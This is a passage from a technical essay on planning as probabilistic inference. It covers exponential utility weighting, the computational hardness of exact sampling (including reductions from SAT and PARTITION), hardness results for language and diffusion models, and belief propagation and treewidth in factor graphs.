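Σ (e^(−1)/n!) × m^n = e^(−1) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + …) = e^(−1) × e^m.

The series in brackets is the Taylor series of the exponential. The factor e^(−1) is the same for every action and cancels, so the planner chooses each action with probability proportional to p(a) exp(E[U|a]), exactly as the expected-utility rule requires. For temperatures other than 1, the planner first divides every utility by T. If some utilities are negative, adding a large enough constant to all of them makes them nonnegative without changing the odds.

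The method's drawback is that its estimates can be noisy. The gamble's weight is 0 in 61% of draws, 1 in 37%, and 10 or more in the remaining 2%. In general, the mean of the squared weight, divided by the square of the mean weight, is exp(E[(U − 1)²]). This ratio is 1 for the safe action, whose weight never varies, and e^5, or about 148, for the gamble. Estimating the gamble's average weight to within about 10% therefore takes some 15,000 draws. At T = 0.1 the ratio rises to e^491, which makes the method useless.

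The weights vary much less if n has mean k instead of 1 and each sampled outcome contributes a factor of 1 + U/(kT) instead of U. The average weight is then exactly exp(E[U|a]/T), and the ratio falls to exp(E[U²]/(kT²)). With k = 100 and T = 1, the gamble's weight typically varies by about 23%. This is about as noisy as averaging a hundred outcomes, but without the bias. Utilities can also be as low as −kT. Cutting T by a factor of ten still requires a hundred times as many outcomes for the same noise.

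Another option is to avoid the exponential. *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (Wu and Khardon, 2022) turns rewards into the probability of an imaginary success, so conditioning on success weights each sequence of actions by its expected reward. In the example, this picks the safe action two thirds of the time. The odds depend on ratios of expected utility instead of differences, so adding a constant to every utility changes the planner's behavior.

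### Planning as its own type of inference

Researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, compare them in one framework and argue that planning is none of the standard ones. Their versions differ in what they sum over and what they maximize:

| Type of inference | What it computes |
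|---|---|
| Marginal | The total weight of all histories, as in the target distribution |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single history with the greatest weight |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions, summing over chance events |
| Planning | The best policy, summing over chance events |

Each calculation amounts to maximizing the average log weight of a history plus an entropy term, and only the entropy term differs. Marginal inference includes the entropy of both actions and outcomes. Planning includes only the entropy of the outcomes, and MAP includes neither. When the dynamics are deterministic, MAP, marginal MAP and planning give the same answer. With chance events, marginal MAP can undervalue a situation because it fixes the actions in advance, as in the game where the agent sees the coin.

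Choosing the right type of inference doesn't by itself stop a planner from overvaluing lucky outcomes. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues maximize the planning objective (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], where R is the total reward and λ is a risk parameter. At λ = 1, the gamble's value under this objective is still 7.0. The objective approaches expected reward only as λ approaches zero, because the penalty for altering the dynamics is proportional to 1/λ and grows without bound.

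They also consider adding a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, which gives the planner two parameters. α determines how random its actions are, and 1/λ is the penalty per nat of luck. Marginal inference is the case α = 1/λ, so its target distribution uses a single temperature for two unrelated purposes. Keeping α fixed while λ goes to zero gives Levine's repair. Averaging n sampled outcomes at T = 1 falls between these two cases, with α = 1 and λ = 1/n.

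### Value belief propagation

Calculating the best policy exactly is feasible when there are few states, but every yes-or-no variable added to the description of the world doubles the number of states. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' algorithm, value belief propagation, can avoid listing every state if each variable depends on only a few others from the previous step. It adapts belief propagation, a method that passes summaries called messages between neighboring parts of a model.

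Messages sent backwards in time carry values, much like V and Q above. Messages sent forwards carry the probability of reaching each local configuration under the current policy, which shows where the values need to be accurate. The algorithm alternates between the two until the messages settle. One pass in each direction gives the exact answer in an ordinary problem with a single list of states, but with many interacting variables the answer is approximate and the messages may never settle. To help the messages settle, the researchers average new messages with old ones and start from marginal inference, moving gradually towards planning. With a hundred yes-or-no variables, two actions and two influences per variable, the main tables for each time step have 1,600 entries.

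The first test of value belief propagation used 5,000 small random problems with four time steps, whose dynamics ranged from deterministic to almost completely random. In the most random problems, it beat every other type of inference, even when the others were computed exactly. In the nearly deterministic ones, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. These problems test how a method treats the agent's later decisions, not whether it prefers gambles. Each has a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal at the end, so the expected exponential of the reward rises with the probability of success, whatever λ is.

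A further problem was designed to isolate that difference. The agent must be at a goal location at the last of seven time steps. It can either keep full control of its movements, so that the right final move depends on where it is, or turn down a knob until any move leads to the goal, which reduces the reward from 1 to 0.33. Value belief propagation kept control and earned 1. An idealized version of SOGBOFA-LC, a leading planner based on marginal MAP, spent its first five moves turning down the knob and earned 0.33. It could replan at every step, but its forecasts never included the ability to react. Perfect MAP inference would average about 0.13.

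The last test followed the setup of Wu and Khardon, using six domains from a 2011 planning competition with ten problems in each. Value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing methods in the four domains that are almost deterministic. It clearly outperformed SOGBOFA-LC in the two more random ones, Game of Life and SysAdmin, though even these are less random than the synthetic problems in which it beat every other method.

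### Later results

In *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025) describe the planning objective as degenerate, meaning that it doesn't lead directly to usable message updates. The 2024 algorithm handles this by adding a little marginal inference, which is the same as giving the policy a small entropy bonus. Nuijten and Lukashchuk also say it is misleading to express the amount of computation in terms of the number of variables, since it grows with the square of the number of states. The 2024 formula includes the number of values each variable can take and the number of variables each one depends on, so the objection matters mainly when those numbers are large.

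A follow-up found only modest benefits from the planning correction. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, compared ordinary belief propagation with value belief propagation in three grid worlds whose layouts the agent doesn't fully know. In Frozen Lake, where the agent must avoid hidden holes, value belief propagation raised the success rate from 51.9% to 54.5%, a difference within the margin of error. In Wumpus World, which has pits and a monster, it raised the rate from 1.2% to 5.5%. In RockSample, where the agent can check rocks before collecting them, the agent walked straight to the exit under both methods.

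Adding terms that reward the agent for gathering information made a much bigger difference. Success rates reached 95.9% in Frozen Lake and 40.7% in Wumpus World, and in RockSample the agent retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the planning correction to agents that are still learning their world model.

The information bonus compensates for the fact that these planners hold the agent's beliefs about the layout fixed during planning, so they can't represent a plan such as "check the rock, and collect it if it looks good". Without the bonus, checking a rock would appear to have no value. If a planner let later actions depend on what the check revealed, expected utility alone would account for the value of checking, just as the agent in the coin game benefits from seeing the coin before it answers.

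## Why exact sampling is intractable in general

The examples so far had either few enough histories to list or utilities simple enough that the agent didn't have to list them. In larger problems, cfoster0's objection that each history's probability depends on the utilities of all the others becomes more serious. The agent has to generate those other histories before it can score them, and generating histories was the original problem.

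DaemonicSigil replied that the procedure isn't circular, because the agent only has to list the other histories, in any order, not sample them. It computes exp(U/T) for each history, then divides each result by their sum. This takes a finite number of steps, none of which needs the final result as an input. However, DaemonicSigil conceded that the number of steps is far too large. For a hundred yes-or-no choices, a machine that added a billion billion terms a second would need about 40,000 years.

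The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of choices, and every history's probability depends on Z, which is a sum over all histories. These facts alone don't imply that exact sampling takes exponential time. A sum with many terms can have a short formula, as it did for the twenty independent choices. A sampler also only has to produce histories at the right frequencies, and it may be able to do that without computing those frequencies.

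### Sampling without Z

Suppose some histories are worth 1 and the rest 0, the prior is uniform, and T is 1. The planner draws a history from the prior and keeps it if it is worth 1. If it is worth 0, the planner keeps it with probability 1/e, or about 37%, and otherwise draws again. Each history worth 1 is then e times as likely to be kept as each history worth 0, exactly as the target distribution requires. The planner needs at most e (about 2.7) draws on average, however many histories there are, and never calculates Z.

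Z is harder to avoid when the utility function is unknown. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, consider a robot that learns what a person wants from examples, assuming that the person chooses them by the exponential rule. Each candidate utility function has its own Z, and the robot can ignore Z only if it is the same for all of them. In one example, a person shows a robot arm the angle at which to hold a cup. One candidate utility function favors a horizontal cup and the other a vertical one, but the first gives every angle a low score. If the person holds the cup horizontally, a robot that ignores Z gives the horizontal preference a probability of only 3% at T = 1, compared with 95% if it uses the correct values of Z.

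A planner that already has its utility function doesn't face this problem, but rejection sampling still becomes slow at low temperatures. At T = 0.01 it can take e^100 draws, or about 10^43. This leaves open whether a faster method could always avoid the slowdown.

### Counting and sampling

*Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) links the difficulty of sampling to that of estimating Z. For a broad class of problems, a fast approximate method for sampling uniformly from a set, such as the solutions to a puzzle, gives a fast approximate method for estimating the set's size, and vice versa. The same reasoning works for weighted histories, with Z in place of the size.

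A planner that can calculate Z can build a history one choice at a time. In the decision tree from the first section, the histories that start with a left turn have 5.437 of the tree's total weight of 9.155, so the planner goes left with probability 59%. It then does the same calculation at the next fork. Estimates of these totals are good enough. If each is within 0.1% of the true value, the probability of building a given history of a hundred choices is within about 22% of the correct one. The planner also knows the probability with which it built each history, so it can correct the remaining error by discarding some of the histories it made too likely.

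Conversely, a planner that can sample histories can estimate Z. It draws many histories, finds the most common first choice and the share of draws that include it, and fixes that choice. It repeats this for each later choice until only one history is left. The product of the shares estimates that history's probability, which equals exp(U/T)/Z, so dividing the history's weight by the product gives an estimate of Z. In the tree, about 59% of sampled histories go left, and half of those take the first ending. That history has a probability of about 0.297 and a weight of 2.718, so the estimate of Z is 2.718/0.297, or 9.15.

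For each yes-or-no choice, the share of the more common answer is easy to measure because it is always at least one half. Counting how often a whole history appears wouldn't work, since in a large problem the planner may never see the same history twice. For a hundred choices, 10,000 draws per choice would give Z to within about 10%, using a million draws in total instead of a sum over every history.

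Both directions require the problem to be self-reducible, which means that fixing one choice leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. For such problems, a planner that avoids calculating Z still faces the difficulty of estimating it.

### A planner that could solve any logic puzzle

The standard way to show that a task is hard is to use it to solve another task that researchers already believe to be hard. For sampling, a convenient choice is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. It asks whether any assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. For example, the formula

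(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

has eight possible assignments, and two of them satisfy it.

Checking whether a given assignment works is easy, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, because a fast algorithm for SAT would give a fast algorithm for all the others. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm for SAT exists, which is equivalent to the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

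Now let a history be an assignment, with U = 1 if it satisfies the formula and U = 0 if it doesn't. The prior is uniform, nothing happens by chance, and the temperature is

T = 1/((n + 4) ln 2).

A satisfying assignment then has weight exp(1/T) = 2^(n+4) = 16 × 2^n. Every other assignment has weight 1, and there are at most 2^n of them, so a single satisfying assignment has at least 16 times the combined weight of the failures. If one exists, the exact planner draws a satisfying assignment at least 94% of the time. For the three-variable formula above, the two satisfying assignments have weight 128 each and the six failures have a combined weight of 6, so the planner succeeds 97.7% of the time.

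A fast sampler could thus decide whether any formula is satisfiable. If it draws a satisfying assignment, the formula is satisfiable. Ten draws in a row would all fail on a satisfiable formula with probability less than one in two trillion, so ten failures are strong evidence that the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast approximate sampler would do nearly as well. Even if its probability of success were 25 percentage points lower, each draw from a satisfiable formula would find a satisfying assignment with probability at least 69%.

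Since the sampler uses random numbers, the formal conclusion is that NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve quickly with a small chance of error. Complexity theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP. The example doesn't need a complicated world, an obscure utility function or enormous utilities. With a hundred variables, setting T to 1 and giving a satisfying assignment a utility of 72 produces the same odds.

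### Exact counts and expected utilities

Calculating Z exactly is harder than sampling. If k assignments satisfy the formula, the unweighted sum is

Z = (2^n − k) + k × exp(1/T).

Anyone who knows Z can solve this equation for k at any temperature. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. At T = 1, the planner can sample exactly in 2.7 draws and estimate Z to within about 1% from 3,000 draws, but calculating Z exactly is still #P-hard. A 1% error in Z is far too large to distinguish k = 0 from k = 1.

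Other problems have a similar gap between exact counting and approximate sampling. Suppose each worker in a firm can do only some of the jobs. Counting the ways to give every worker a different job they can do is #P-hard, but a fast method can sample these assignments almost uniformly, and so estimate how many there are.

Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, showed how far sampling is from exact counting. Their algorithm samples the solutions of any problem in NP exactly uniformly, provided it can call a subroutine that answers SAT questions instantly:

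1. Use a random function to divide the solutions into cells, each with fewer than 2n² members.
2. Pick a cell at random and list its members with the help of the subroutine.
3. Pick a random number from 1 to 2n² and output that entry on the list. If the list is too short, start again from step 2.

Every solution is equally likely to be the output, even if the cells differ in size, because each has the same chance of being in the chosen cell and at the chosen position. The algorithm never computes the number of solutions. A planner whose weights are whole numbers could use it by giving each history as many numbered copies as its weight and sampling a copy. So if the weight of any given history is easy to calculate, exact sampling is no harder than SAT, apart from the need for random numbers and for rounding the weights.

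Planning for expected utility is probably harder than that. Suppose the agent sets some of a formula's variables and coin tosses set the rest. The problem is to decide whether the agent has a setting that makes the formula true at least half the time. In a 1998 paper on probabilistic planning, Michael Littman, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk called this problem E-MAJSAT and proved it complete for the class NP^PP. Roughly, the agent must search for a plan, as in SAT, and also compare counts of outcomes to evaluate each plan.

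Sampling from the target distribution doesn't require the second task, because the planner can calculate a history's weight without knowing what else might have happened. The wishful planner from the previous section therefore has an easier problem than a planner that maximizes expected utility. In practice the difference may be small, because 2,500 simulated runs are enough to estimate a plan's success rate to within about one percentage point. Exact counts matter when two plans are nearly tied or success is very rare.

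### Predicting forwards and conditioning on the end

A uniform prior doesn't help a planner find satisfying assignments. A good world model would give sensible histories higher probability, but that doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty. Researchers know most about this in language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a known probability for each.

It is easy to generate a text this way and calculate its probability. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that it is much harder to calculate the probability that a text of a given length will end in the word "love". If the tokens were independent, one query would be enough. But in a real language model the last word depends on everything before it, so the exact answer is a sum over all possible beginnings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of twenty tokens,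 that sum has about 2 × 10^89 terms.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that such sums can be #P-hard even when every individual prediction is easy to compute. Its example is a model that writes a random assignment to a formula's variables and then checks it. The text ends there if the assignment satisfies the formula; otherwise, the model adds one more random symbol before ending. The probability of the shorter length is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so calculating it exactly means counting the satisfying assignments.

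*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if P ≠ NP, there are a fast language model and an easily checked condition for which no fast token-by-token generator can produce exactly the texts that the model could write and that meet the condition. Suppose the model writes a formula followed by an assignment, and the condition is that the assignment satisfies the formula. The ideal generator would give a formula nonzero probability as the start of a text exactly when the formula had a solution. If the generator were fast, checking that probability would solve SAT quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

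### An ideal diffusion model

*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) examines which simple utility functions are tractable when the prior comes from a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step it uses the score, which gives the direction in which the logarithm of the noisy data's probability density rises fastest, and how steeply it rises. The paper assumes the scores are perfect, treats a history as a list x of d numbers, and sets T to 1.

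If the utility is linear, a weighted sum b·x, sampling is easy. At noise level σ, between 0 and 1, the score of the target distribution is

new score at x = b/√(1 − σ²) + old score at (x + σ²b/√(1 − σ²)).

Each step therefore requires one query to the original model, at a shifted point, and adds a constant term in the direction of b. Moitra and colleagues remark that earlier researchers seem to have missed this simple result.

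A small change to the utility makes sampling intractable. Let U(x) = −c(w·x)², where c is positive. This rank-one quadratic still depends only on the weighted sum w·x, but it is now highest when that sum is zero. A utility that penalizes the squared gap between income and spending has this form.

The proof uses the PARTITION problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. For 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 the answer is yes, since 7 + 8 = 4 + 5 + 6. In general, PARTITION is as hard as SAT. The proof turns it into a sampling problem as follows:

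1. For each number on the list, let the corresponding entry of x be +1 or −1, depending on which group the number joins. The prior makes each equally likely.
2. Let w be the list of numbers, so that w·x is the difference between the two totals.
3. Set c = d + 5. A perfect split has a utility of 0 and a weight of 1. Any other split has a difference of at least 1, so its weight is at most e^(−(d+5)).
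4. There are at most 2^d imperfect splits, so their combined weight is at most 2^d × e^(−(d+5)), which is less than 0.01.
5. If a perfect split exists, so does its mirror image, and together they weigh at least 2. The target distribution therefore gives perfect splits a probability of at least 200/201.

In the example, c is 10. Swapping the 6 and the 7 leaves a difference of 2, which reduces the weight from 1 to e^(−40).

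A diffusion model produces continuous numbers, so the last step rounds each one to +1 or −1 and checks the totals. An approximate sampler within the distance specified by Moitra and colleagues would find a perfect split more than 90% of the time whenever one exists. If the sampler were fast for every such problem, NP would be contained in BPP. A better world model wouldn't help, because the prior is a set of independent coin tosses and its scores are already easy to calculate exactly.

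The proof depends on hard cases of PARTITION, in which the numbers grow exponentially with the length of the list. When the numbers are small, a computer can solve PARTITION quickly by tracking which totals are possible. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the numbers. Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist but leave the question open.

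Reversing the sign of the utility makes the rank-one problem tractable. The planner is now rewarded for making w·x large in either direction, and it can use the identity

exp((w·x)²/2) = the average of exp(z × w·x), where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

For each value of z, the right-hand side is the exponential of a linear utility, which is the easy case. The algorithm picks z with the appropriate probability and then samples with that linear utility. Computing these probabilities requires Z for each z. The algorithm starts at z = 0, where Z is 1, and moves outwards in small steps, using samples to estimate how much Z changes at each step. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani use samples to estimate a count in a similar way.

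The method becomes slow when the utility adds up the squares of many different sums, because the number of combinations of z values grows exponentially. Moitra and colleagues show that no fast method exists for the general case unless NP is contained in BPP. Their proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each link between the groups adds only d + 100 to the utility, so the proof doesn't need exponentially large numbers.

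All these results assume perfect scores. A trained model's errors are small on average over histories drawn from the prior, but a planner with a strong preference may apply the model to histories that the prior almost never produces. How such errors affect the fast algorithms is an open question.

### How many draws a language model saves

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure how much a good prior helps. Their learner tries to approximate the target distribution by drawing responses from a language model, which serves as the prior, and it can request noisy scores for some of them. They define the coverage coefficient as the largest value of P(h)/p(h), the factor by which the target distribution raises a history's probability. A low coefficient means the prior already produces the best responses fairly often.

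In the worst case, the number of draws must provably be at least roughly the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(R/T), where R is the highest possible score. This bound holds even if the learner can also sample from other distributions of the same exponential form. It doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because it concerns the number of draws rather than computing time. It applies only to algorithms that use the model solely as a source of samples, not to those that exploit its internal structure.

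In the twenty-choice problem, the coverage coefficient is about 2,000 at T = 1. At T = 0.2 it is 917,000, close to the total number of plans. The coefficient for a single choice at T = 1 is only 1.46, and raising that to the twentieth power gives the 2,000. An algorithm that can evaluate choices one at a time therefore has a much easier task. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind for language models, with coverage measured per token instead of per response, assuming that the value of a partial response is a linear function of known features.

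Obtaining more scores doesn't avoid the bound. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that needs only a moderate number of scores, regardless of coverage, because it selects informative responses to score, but finding those responses is difficult. The number of draws used by their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, grows as a fixed power of the coverage coefficient and the number of scores, so it is fast whenever coverage is good.

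### Sharpening a model's own distribution

Some researchers use a language model's confidence as the utility, setting U(h) = log p(h). They sample from the power distribution, which is proportional to p(h)^α for some α > 1. This is the target distribution with temperature T = 1/(α − 1), so α = 4 corresponds to T = 1/3.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call exact sampling from this distribution intractable because Z is a sum over exponentially many texts. The size of the sum isn't enough to prove intractability, as the twenty-choice problem shows. They do prove that an obvious shortcut, raising the probability of each next token to the power α as the model writes, fails.

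Suppose a model starts with A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time. After A only one ending is possible, and after B there are a hundred equally likely endings. With α = 4, the shortcut gives A a probability of only 1.2%, because A is the less likely first token. The power distribution gives A a probability above 99.9%, because the text that starts with A is far more likely than any single text that starts with B. The right probability for the first token therefore depends on everything that could follow it.

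Adapting the satisfiability construction gives the missing proof. Suppose a model writes a random assignment for a formula with n variables, then adds m zeros if the assignment satisfies the formula and m random bits otherwise. Each satisfying text has probability 2^(−n). Each failed assignment spreads the same probability over 2^m texts, so at α = 4 their combined weight is 2^(−3m) times that of one satisfying text. If m is at least (n + 4)/3, one satisfying text outweighs all the failures by at least 16 to 1, as before. For a hundred variables, 35 extra bits are enough. A fast sampler for the power distribution would therefore solve SAT.

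*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) proves a related result for the limit as α goes to infinity, where only the most likely text remains. Finding that text is NP-hard even for a simple kind of model that can quickly sample texts and calculate their probabilities. The paper avoids this problem in its algorithms by assuming good coverage.

### Temperature and typical cases

The satisfiability construction needs a temperature that falls as the formula gets longer, and at higher temperatures the difficulty disappears. For a formula with a hundred variables, rejection sampling takes an average of at most 2.7 draws at T = 1 and at most 22,000 at T = 0.1. At T = 0.0139, the temperature used in the construction, it can take an average of 2 × 10^31 draws.

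Sampling at the higher temperatures does not give the planner an easy way to find rare solutions. If only one assignment satisfies the formula, the target distribution at T = 0.1 gives it a probability of about 2 × 10^(−26), so a planner that never sampled it would still be almost exact. In this example, sampling becomes hard at about the temperature where the exact planner starts to find the solution.

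Sampling can still be hard at a moderate temperature, because the difficulty depends on how large the differences in utility are relative to T. In the power distribution example, T stays at one third, but the gap between the log probabilities of good and bad texts grows with the length of the formula.

The hardness results for computing time also rest on conjectures, since nobody has proved that P ≠ NP or that NP isn't contained in BPP. They concern the worst case, implying that every fast sampler fails on some formulas, but those formulas may not resemble the problems an agent faces. SAT solvers routinely handle formulas from chip design and software testing with many thousands of variables, although they can't solve some other formulas with a few hundred. If each condition in a formula links only variables that are close together in some ordering, even exact counting is fast.

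## World models in which exact sampling is cheap

A planning problem has this kind of ordering when each state depends only on the previous one. DaemonicSigil used such structure to answer the objection that exact sampling takes too long. If the world model is a factor graph with few or no loops, the planner can add a few factors for exp(U/T) and then run the belief propagation algorithm. DaemonicSigil named this design ThermodynamicBot-F.

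### Factor graphs

A factor graph replaces one enormous table of weights with many small tables, called factors. Each factor covers only a few variables, such as the town a traveler is in on Tuesday, and gives a nonnegative number for every combination of their values. The weight of a history is the product of the numbers from all the factors. In the graph, a line joins each factor to each variable it covers. If the lines form no closed loops, the graph is a tree.

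Utility fits into this scheme when it is a sum of parts, because its exponential is then a product with one factor for each part. A factor that depends on one variable attaches only to that variable, and a factor that depends on two neighboring variables can merge with the factor already between them, so neither adds a loop. A factor that links two distant variables closes a loop. ThermodynamicBot-F therefore needs both a tree-shaped world model and a utility function whose factors add no loops. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a similar controller, which attaches preferred future observations to the model instead of using a reward function and finds its actions by ordinary inference.

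For a small example, suppose a traveler in town A will spend each of the next three days in A or B. A day in B is worth 1, and changing towns costs 2. With T = 1 and a uniform prior, the factor between one day and the next is:

| | Next day in A | Next day in B |
|---|---|---|
| Today in A | 1 | 0.368 |
| Today in B | 0.135 | 2.718 |

### Passing messages

Belief propagation works inwards from the ends of the tree. At each variable it computes a message, a list with one number per possible value. Each number is the total weight of all possible assignments to the variables further out on the branch, given that value.

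With one day left, the total weight is 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 from town A and 0.135 + 2.718 = 2.854 from town B. With two days left, each possible next day brings its own total with it:

- From A: 1 × 1.368 + 0.368 × 2.854 = 2.418
- From B: 0.135 × 1.368 + 2.718 × 2.854 = 7.942

With all three days left, the total from A is 2.418 + 0.368 × 7.942 = 5.34. This is Z, the combined weight of all eight histories.

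The planner then draws a history by working forwards. B accounts for 0.368 × 7.942 = 2.92 of the 5.34, so the traveler goes to B on the first day with probability 55%, and then stays there on the second day with probability 98%. The messages cancel in the product of the three draws' probabilities, leaving the history's weight divided by Z, so the sample is exact.

A planner that considered only the first day would go to B 27% of the time, because the move reduces utility by more than the first day at B adds. The messages let the planner also account for the good days that follow.

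If the tree branches, the algorithm multiplies the messages from the branches at the variable where they meet. This method saves work because many histories share an ending, and it adds up each ending only once. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (Peyrard, Cros and colleagues, 2015) traces the saving to the rule that ab + ac = a(b + c), where the right-hand side needs one multiplication instead of two. The same rule holds if "take the larger" replaces addition, so a similar backward pass finds the single best history. On a tree, drawing an exact sample takes about as much computation as finding the best plan.

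### Ten states and twenty steps

The reduction in work is small in the traveler's problem but grows quickly with the number of steps, because doubling the steps squares the number of histories and only doubles the work of the two passes. A chain of 20 steps with 10 possible states at each has 10^20 histories, and a computer that scored a billion a second would take about 3,000 years to score them all. The backward pass takes 100 multiplications per step, one for each pair of current and next states, or about 2,000 in total. The forward pass adds at most 200.

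The backward numbers are values in disguise. If β(x) is the message at state x, define V(x) = T log β(x). The recursion then becomes

V(x) = T log Σ exp((r(x, x′) + V(x′))/T),

where r is the reward for moving from x to x′. This is the soft value function from the discussion of causal entropy, for a world without chance events. As T approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary rule of taking the largest value of r + V. In the example, being in B after the first day has a soft value of 2.07, against 0.88 for A. The difference is a little more than the point the traveler loses by moving, so going to B is slightly more likely than not.

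Soft value also includes a bonus for having many options. The traveler's starting value is 1.68, although the best history has a utility of only 1. The sampled histories have an average utility of 0.32, and the remaining 1.36 is T times the entropy of the history distribution. Rahme and Adams prefer to use "value" to mean the average utility.

If chance plays a part, each factor also contains the world model's transition probabilities. Belief propagation still samples exactly from the target distribution, so it doesn't remove the wishful thinking. The repair based on causal entropy also needs only one backward pass, but it combines the messages differently. At T = 1, it replaces the ordinary average of β over chance outcomes with the geometric average, so the recursion is no longer linear in β.

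### Agents that can pay for luck

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes a class of problems in which the linear recursion gives the right answer. The agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. It incurs a penalty q(x) for being in state x, plus a penalty equal to the KL divergence between its chosen probabilities and the passive dynamics p, which describe what happens if it does nothing. Levine warned that a real agent can't control its luck, but this agent can, and the problem includes the KL penalty for doing so.

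Let v(x) be the lowest expected future cost from x. Todorov calls z(x) = exp(−v(x)) the desirability of the state, and shows that

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′).

The best probability of moving to x′ is proportional to p(x′|x) z(x′). For example, if the agent loses 1 unit of utility when a fair coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, the agent should bias the coin to land heads 27% of the time. If it eliminated heads altogether, the penalty for changing the odds would exceed the utility saved.

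Linearity adds little when the number of steps is fixed, because a backward pass is already fast. It helps when the agent acts until it reaches a goal, because the values of the states then depend on one another in a circle. Policy iteration, a standard method, repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy, while Todorov solves a single set of linear equations. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, his method found shortest paths about five times faster than dynamic programming. The path lengths were approximate, but rounding them down made them exact.

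The class comes with several conditions:

- The cost of control must be the KL divergence from the passive dynamics. The cost of each state can be anything.
- Control and noise must be able to cause the same transitions. The agent can't do anything that could never happen by chance.
- Control must be expensive where noise is small.
- The agent can't discount future costs, because a discount factor puts a power on z and makes the equation nonlinear.

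Todorov also approximates ordinary problems, which have a fixed list of actions, with problems in this class. In a machine-repair example, the resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the best one, while a random policy cost 64% more. Todorov gives no general bound on the error.

Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, had already obtained a linear equation for continuous motion. Control and random noise both push the system, and the cost of control is quadratic. If R is the matrix of control costs and ν the covariance of the noise, Rν must equal a single number λ times the identity matrix. λ then acts as the temperature, and

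exp(−J/λ) = the average of exp(−cost/λ) over uncontrolled paths,

where J is the lowest expected cost and the averaged cost leaves out control. The planner can therefore estimate J by simulating a system that nobody is steering. Noise may only enter where control does. If a motor changes a cart's speed, for instance, random forces may disturb the speed but can't move the cart sideways. *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) makes the same assumption about noise and control cost.

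In one of Kappen's examples, a particle must pass through one of two narrow gaps, at +1 and −1. Suppose it is at 0.5 and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time. With two units of time left, the optimal control pushes the particle towards the middle at a rate of 0.13. With half a unit left, it pushes the particle towards the nearer gap at a rate of 0.52. Waiting takes less control effort early on because the noise alone may carry the particle to either gap.

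Even a linear equation has 2^100 unknowns, one for each state, when the world is described by a hundred yes-or-no variables. Simulating paths avoids listing every state, but the resulting estimates can be inaccurate. In another two-gap problem, most of Kappen's uncontrolled paths hit the wall, and estimates of J from 100,000 paths were still off by up to about 6.

### What loops cost

The planner can still compute exact sums over a graph with loops by removing the variables one at a time. To remove a variable, it combines all the factors that involve it into one table covering the variable and its neighbors, then sums over the variable's values. The neighbors now share a factor, even if they didn't before.

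The cost depends on how large these tables become. The treewidth of a graph is the largest number of neighbors that any variable has when its turn comes, under the best order of removal. For variables with ten values each and a treewidth of w, the work is roughly the number of variables times 10^(w+1):

| Graph | Treewidth | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of 20 variables | 1 | 2,000 |
| A ring of 20 variables | 2 | 20,000 |
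| Ten such chains side by side, each interacting with the next at every step | 10 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Twenty such chains | 20 | 4 × 10^23 |

Peyrard and colleagues conclude that the number of variables isn't the limiting factor, and recommend checking the treewidth before turning to approximations. Finding the best order in which to eliminate variables is difficult in general, but fast algorithms find good ones.

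Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, reached the limit on a toy block-stacking problem. With four blocks, six locations and eleven time steps, the treewidth method needed tables covering up to about a dozen variables and about 15 gigabytes of memory.

A better exact algorithm is unlikely to avoid this much computation for every model. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, prove that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time, assuming that satisfiability problems with three variables per condition take exponential time. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) similarly finds that low treewidth is the only property of the graph that ensures fast inference. Both results concern algorithms that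 must work whatever numbers the factors contain, whereas an algorithm for one particular model can also exploit its numbers.

### Utilities that look back

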